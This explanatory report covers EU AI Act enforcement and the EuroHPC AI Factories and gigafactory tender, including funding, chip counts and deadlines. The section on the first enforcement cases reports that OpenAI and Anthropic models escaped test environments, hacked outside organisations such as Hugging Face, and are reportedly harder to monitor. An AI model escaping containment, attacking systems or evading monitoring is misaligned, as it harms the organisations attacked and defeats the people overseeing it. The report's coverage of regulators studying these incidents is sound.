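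According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them since 2 August 2026, and companies that don't comply can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The Commission can also interview a company's staff or cut off its access to the EU market. A new online tool lets employees of AI companies report violations confidentially.

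### The first cases: OpenAI and Anthropic

The powers came just after two serious incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet through an unknown software flaw and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic said that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing.

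The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. According to Uuk, it followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

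On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies as of 6 December.

The main legal difficulty is that the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the companies might still have failed in their duty to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act imposes such a duty. Whether the exemption applies may depend on which models were involved. One of OpenAI's two was Sol, its flagship at the time, and the exemption would be harder to apply if Sol was already on the EU market.

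The cases would also test the concerns about bias early on. Both companies are American, so a fine could look like protectionism, and a decision not to act like a concession to Washington. The Commission's position would be easier to defend than in many disputes, because both companies have disclosed the hacks themselves.

Some critics think it has moved too slowly. Voss said in autumn 2026 that enforcement was not at the level he would like. In November a group of civil society organisations, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, including fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the strictest rules rely too heavily on what developers report about their own models, and that the EU needs to be able to check those reports itself.

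## Have the AI Factories helped startups, and why did the EU turn to gigafactories?

EuroHPC's supercomputers have helped some European companies train AI models, but it is hard to tell from the usage totals how much startups have benefited. The EU turned to gigafactories because even its largest AI Factories are too small for the most advanced models. EuroHPC opened a tender for up to seven gigafactories in July 2026. By early December it had not selected any, and only €1 billion of the planned €5 billion in EU money was firm.

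### How companies have used the supercomputers

EuroHPC awarded about 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects between December 2021 and October 2025, according to Wood. A node is one of the computers that make up a supercomputer, and in EuroHPC's GPU systems it holds about four GPUs on average. The total includes awards to universities, public bodies and companies, for scientific simulations as well as AI. Most of that period came before the AI Factories opened to startups in April 2025.

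Counts of companies that an AI Factory has assisted need similar care, because the factories also offer advice and training. A firm that sent two people to a course may appear in the same total as one that trained a model for months. The course may be just as useful to the firm, but attendance is weak evidence of demand for supercomputers. One task of an EU project to coordinate the network is to develop common indicators of the factories' impact, which should make their figures easier to compare.

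TildeOpen, a language model with more than 30 billion parameters (the values a model adjusts during training), is the clearest example of a model that a company has built on these machines. Tilde, an established Latvian language-technology company, trained it on LUMI and JUPITER (Lemke and Schneider, 2025, *The European Union's AI Factories*). Tilde was one of the four winners of the Large AI Grand Challenge. An equal split of the 8 million GPU hours would give each winner 2 million, or 40 times the maximum for a Fast Lane project. At an assumed commercial price of €2 per GPU hour, that would be worth €4 million, a large sum for a small or medium-sized company but well below the "tens of millions" that the Commission gave as the upper limit of possible savings.

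TildeOpen is good evidence that a European company can train a mid-sized model on public supercomputers. It is weaker evidence that the AI Factories have helped startups, because Tilde won its computing time in a competition that predates them.

### What two studies found

Lemke and Schneider, writing for the technology think tank interface, examined the 13 AI Factories that EuroHPC selected before October 2025. They concluded that the factories suit research and medium-sized models but are not enough to boost commercial AI across the EU.

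Lemke and Schneider also argue that research-led consortia may concentrate on training and sharing knowledge, while startups need help closer to the market. At least ten of the 13 factory consortia include a university or research organisation, and research institutions alone lead the Swedish and Greek factories and PIAST in Poland. Only slightly more than half have a partner that is from the private sector or supports companies. Three factories offer connections to funders, and one pays for proofs of concept.

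The factories are also less specialised than their descriptions suggest. Nine of the 13 cover at least five sectors, and only HammerHAI exclusively targets its region's strong industries, such as car making in Stuttgart. Many of the machines also run scientific simulations, and they cannot expand a user's capacity on demand as a commercial cloud provider can. According to the study, their main commercial uses are therefore prototyping and fine-tuning (adapting an existing model).

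This evidence concerns the factories' design, and only indirectly their results. A research centre can still serve companies well, and most of the new AI-optimised machines had not arrived when Lemke and Schneider wrote.

A later study, Interface's *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (2026), draws on ten interviews in Poland with five AI startups, one AI Factory host, and four industry associations and research bodies. Three of the startups work in healthcare and life sciences, and two in space and defence. The startups welcomed free computing time, as long as access was quick and involved little paperwork, their data and intellectual property were safe, and they could switch easily between AI Factories and commercial cloud. They valued local support staff and access to data just as highly.

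Ten interviews are too few to show how large the demand is. Neither Polish factory was operating yet, so the startups could only describe what they expected to need. The researchers also chose startups in regulated sectors of strategic importance, where control over data matters more than in most markets. Still, the five startups had a use for a supercomputer even though none of them builds large language models. This counters the argument that Europe needs little public computing because it has few developers of such models.

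The Commission can point to a more favourable evaluation study, quoted in a document published by the Council of the European Union, which found EuroHPC "particularly effective" in building supercomputing infrastructure and opening it to researchers, industry and the public sector. That finding covers EuroHPC's work under Horizon Europe and its predecessor, Horizon 2020, much of which predates the AI Factories. EuroHPC may well be good at building shared scientific machines but find it harder to serve startups.

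### The problem of scale

The Council of the European Union conceded in the recitals of Regulation 2026/150 that the most advanced AI Factories would be able to develop "mainly middle-range AI models". It expected the next generation of frontier models, the most capable ones, to need at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful AI Factories have.

JUPITER has about 24,000 chips. According to Lemke and Schneider, the American company xAI had 200,000 at its Colossus site in Memphis in 2025, more than eight times as many, and other AI companies were planning larger sites. The gap has probably widened since.

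Training time depends largely on the number of chips. If the chips were equally fast and worked together equally well, a model that took one month to train on 200,000 of them would take more than eight months on 24,000. The developer would need the whole of JUPITER for that time, but EuroHPC and Germany have to share it among many users. Companies like Tilde can do useful work with far less, so the shortage mainly affects developers who want to compete at the frontier.

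### From InvestAI to the tender

Von der Leyen announced in February 2025 that the EU would mobilise €20 billion for several gigafactories, according to the European Commission's *AI Gigafactories* page. The money was to come from private investors, the EU, the European Investment Bank and national budgets. The €20 billion was part of InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion for AI. In April 2025 the Commission included the gigafactories in its AI Continent Action Plan, which aims to make the EU a global leader in AI.

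The Commission then invited informal expressions of interest. Lemke and Schneider count 76 responses and the Commission 77, for 60 sites in 16 Member States. Many companies and regions therefore wanted to build a gigafactory with public support, but the responses do not measure demand for renting one.

The plans changed several times after that. According to EuroHPC's draft slides from 2025, public grants would cover up to 35% of the computing investment, and the official call would open by the end of that year. The Commission first planned for five sites, but later reports ranged from two to seven. In December 2025 the Commission moved the procurement to EuroHPC, according to Interface. The gigafactories were originally meant for training frontier models, but their purpose widened to include inference, the everyday running of finished models.

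Regulation 2026/150 provided the legal basis for gigafactories in January 2026. The EU may pay up to 17% of the investment in a gigafactory's computing infrastructure, or commit to buying access time of the same value. Participating States must at least match the EU's contribution, and the consortium that builds the gigafactory covers the remaining investment and all running costs. SMEs and larger growing firms can use the EU's share of the computing time for free for their own innovation. A company under EU control must coordinate each consortium.

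EuroHPC opened the tender on 30 July 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divides the gigafactories into two sizes and two phases. The chip numbers are in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, so a site with faster chips needs fewer of them. The last row is calculated from the 17% limit.

| | Medium-scale (Lot 1) | Large-scale (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gigafactories | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips, Phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
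| Minimum chips, Phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per gigafactory, Phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per gigafactory, Phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Computing investment needed to receive the full EU amount | about €2.9 billion | about €5.9 billion |

A medium-scale gigafactory would start with 25,000 chips, making it barely larger than JUPITER. Together, the seven gigafactories would have at least 220,000 chips in Phase 1, only slightly more than xAI had at one site in 2025. They would reach 600,000 in Phase 2, but the EU does not yet have the money for that phase.

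### How much of the €30 billion is committed

The advertised total is €30 billion, with €10 billion from the EU and national governments and €20 billion from private investors. The private share alone now equals the total given for the gigafactories in February 2025.

The EU is to provide up to €5 billion of public money, and the Participating States at least as much. Of the EU's share, only the €1 billion for Phase 1 is firm (4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million). The other €4 billion depends on the creation of a successor to EuroHPC and on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, which the Member States and the Parliament are still negotiating. With matching national money, the public commitment for Phase 1 is €2 billion, a fifth of the advertised public share and about 7% of the €30 billion.

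The private share may have to exceed €20 billion. The 17% limit on EU funding applies only to computing infrastructure, so the consortia would have to invest about €29.4 billion in it before the EU could pay its full €5 billion (5 ÷ 0.17). Buildings and running costs would be extra. EuroHPC JU estimates that each gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion.

The timing of the payments adds to the burden on investors. EuroHPC chose to buy computing time instead of giving grants, and it will spread its payments over five years from the day a gigafactory starts operating. The consortia therefore have to finance construction themselves before they receive any of the public €10 billion, although having a guaranteed public customer should make it easier for them to borrow.

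### Where the tender stands

The original deadline for bids was 12 November 2026. In October EuroHPC extended it to 3 December, after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because three weeks of the original period remained and bidders for large contracts often submit just before the deadline.

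The next extension came on 5 November, when EuroHPC moved the deadline for the medium-scale gigafactories to 4 February 2027. This was to give governments time to complete their budget procedures and submit financial commitments, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The Regulation requires a host country to commit its share before the call opens, but some of the national money was apparently still missing three months after it opened.

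The deadline for the large-scale gigafactories has reportedly moved again, to 30 December, to give bidders more time (Europa Press report of 30 November, in El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*, 2026).

Eighteen Member States have joined the procurement, according to Agence Europe, and several groups are preparing bids. Spain's consortium includes the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, Telefónica, the construction group ACS and the AI company Multiverse Computing. Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton plan to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026).

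EuroHPC expects to select the winners in early 2027, and the sites should begin operating within 18 months, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026). Phase 1 sites would probably be running by the second half of 2028. Phase 2 allows up to another 12 months once the new money is available, so the first full-size gigafactory may not be ready until 2029.

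### Who would use them?

Public buyers would account for at most about a third of the computing investment, so the consortia need other customers for most of the capacity. The startups in the Polish study did not see gigafactory access as a current priority. Some frontier developers prefer to build their own sites, such as France's Mistral, which recently borrowed $830 million for a data centre.

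Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that the most likely large customers are the American cloud companies the EU wants to depend on less. The tender lets these companies rent capacity as "anchor customers", whose long-term contracts help pay for a site, and exempts their services from its general sovereignty conditions. They would still go through the user screening, which covers the whole facility.

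EuroHPC says early contracts with large customers make a gigafactory viable while European demand grows. Bidders must show evidence of customer interest and explain how they will bring in more European users over time. This is a reasonable way to finance a data centre, but it is risky for the EU if European demand does not appear. A gigafactory that depends on American tenants for most of its income would then find it hard to replace them, even if it had planned to bring in more European users.

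Including inference makes the case for demand stronger than it was in 2025, because few European companies train frontier models but many could use finished ones. In Phase 1 of the tender, half the public computing time at medium-scale sites and 40% at large-scale sites is for ready-to-use AI services, aimed mainly at SMEs and public administrations. But including inference also weakens the original argument for size, since running models for many small customers does not require 100,000 chips in one place.

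### American chips in European buildings

The tender requires European control over the site, its operation and its data, but not European chips. Bidders must plan for a European software system by the fourth year of operation, but the tender only encourages them to introduce European hardware by Phase 2. According to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, the Commission has also signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies and follow up on the EU–US trade deal.

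The selection rules may deepen this dependence because they reward the newest and most powerful processors. Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the rules were pushing consortia towards Nvidia's most expensive chips. EuroHPC says it uses the H100 only as a reference point and that any sufficiently powerful chip qualifies, but a bidder that wants a high score in 2026 has few alternatives to American suppliers.

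The European AI Forum, an association representing over 3,000 European AI companies, still backed the gigafactories in a letter to EuroHPC's Governing Board, *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), but pressed for European sovereignty in the selection. European ownership can protect a hospital's data from a foreign court order but cannot guarantee chip deliveries, a problem the EU would also have with smaller sites.

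### Between a factory and a gigafactory

A startup that outgrows an AI Factory may still be far too small to rent a large part of a gigafactory. Lemke and Schneider warned that gigafactories would have to give companies more flexible access than the factories do. The Polish startups wanted to be able to move their work between public machines and commercial cloud.

The Regulation closes part of the gap. An existing AI Factory may grow into a gigafactory, in which case the EU counts the money it has already paid towards its 17%. Because SMEs get free access, a startup could also use a small part of a gigafactory without renting it commercially. Whether this works will depend on the access conditions, which EuroHPC's Governing Board can set, and on how easily a company can move its software and data from one site to the other.
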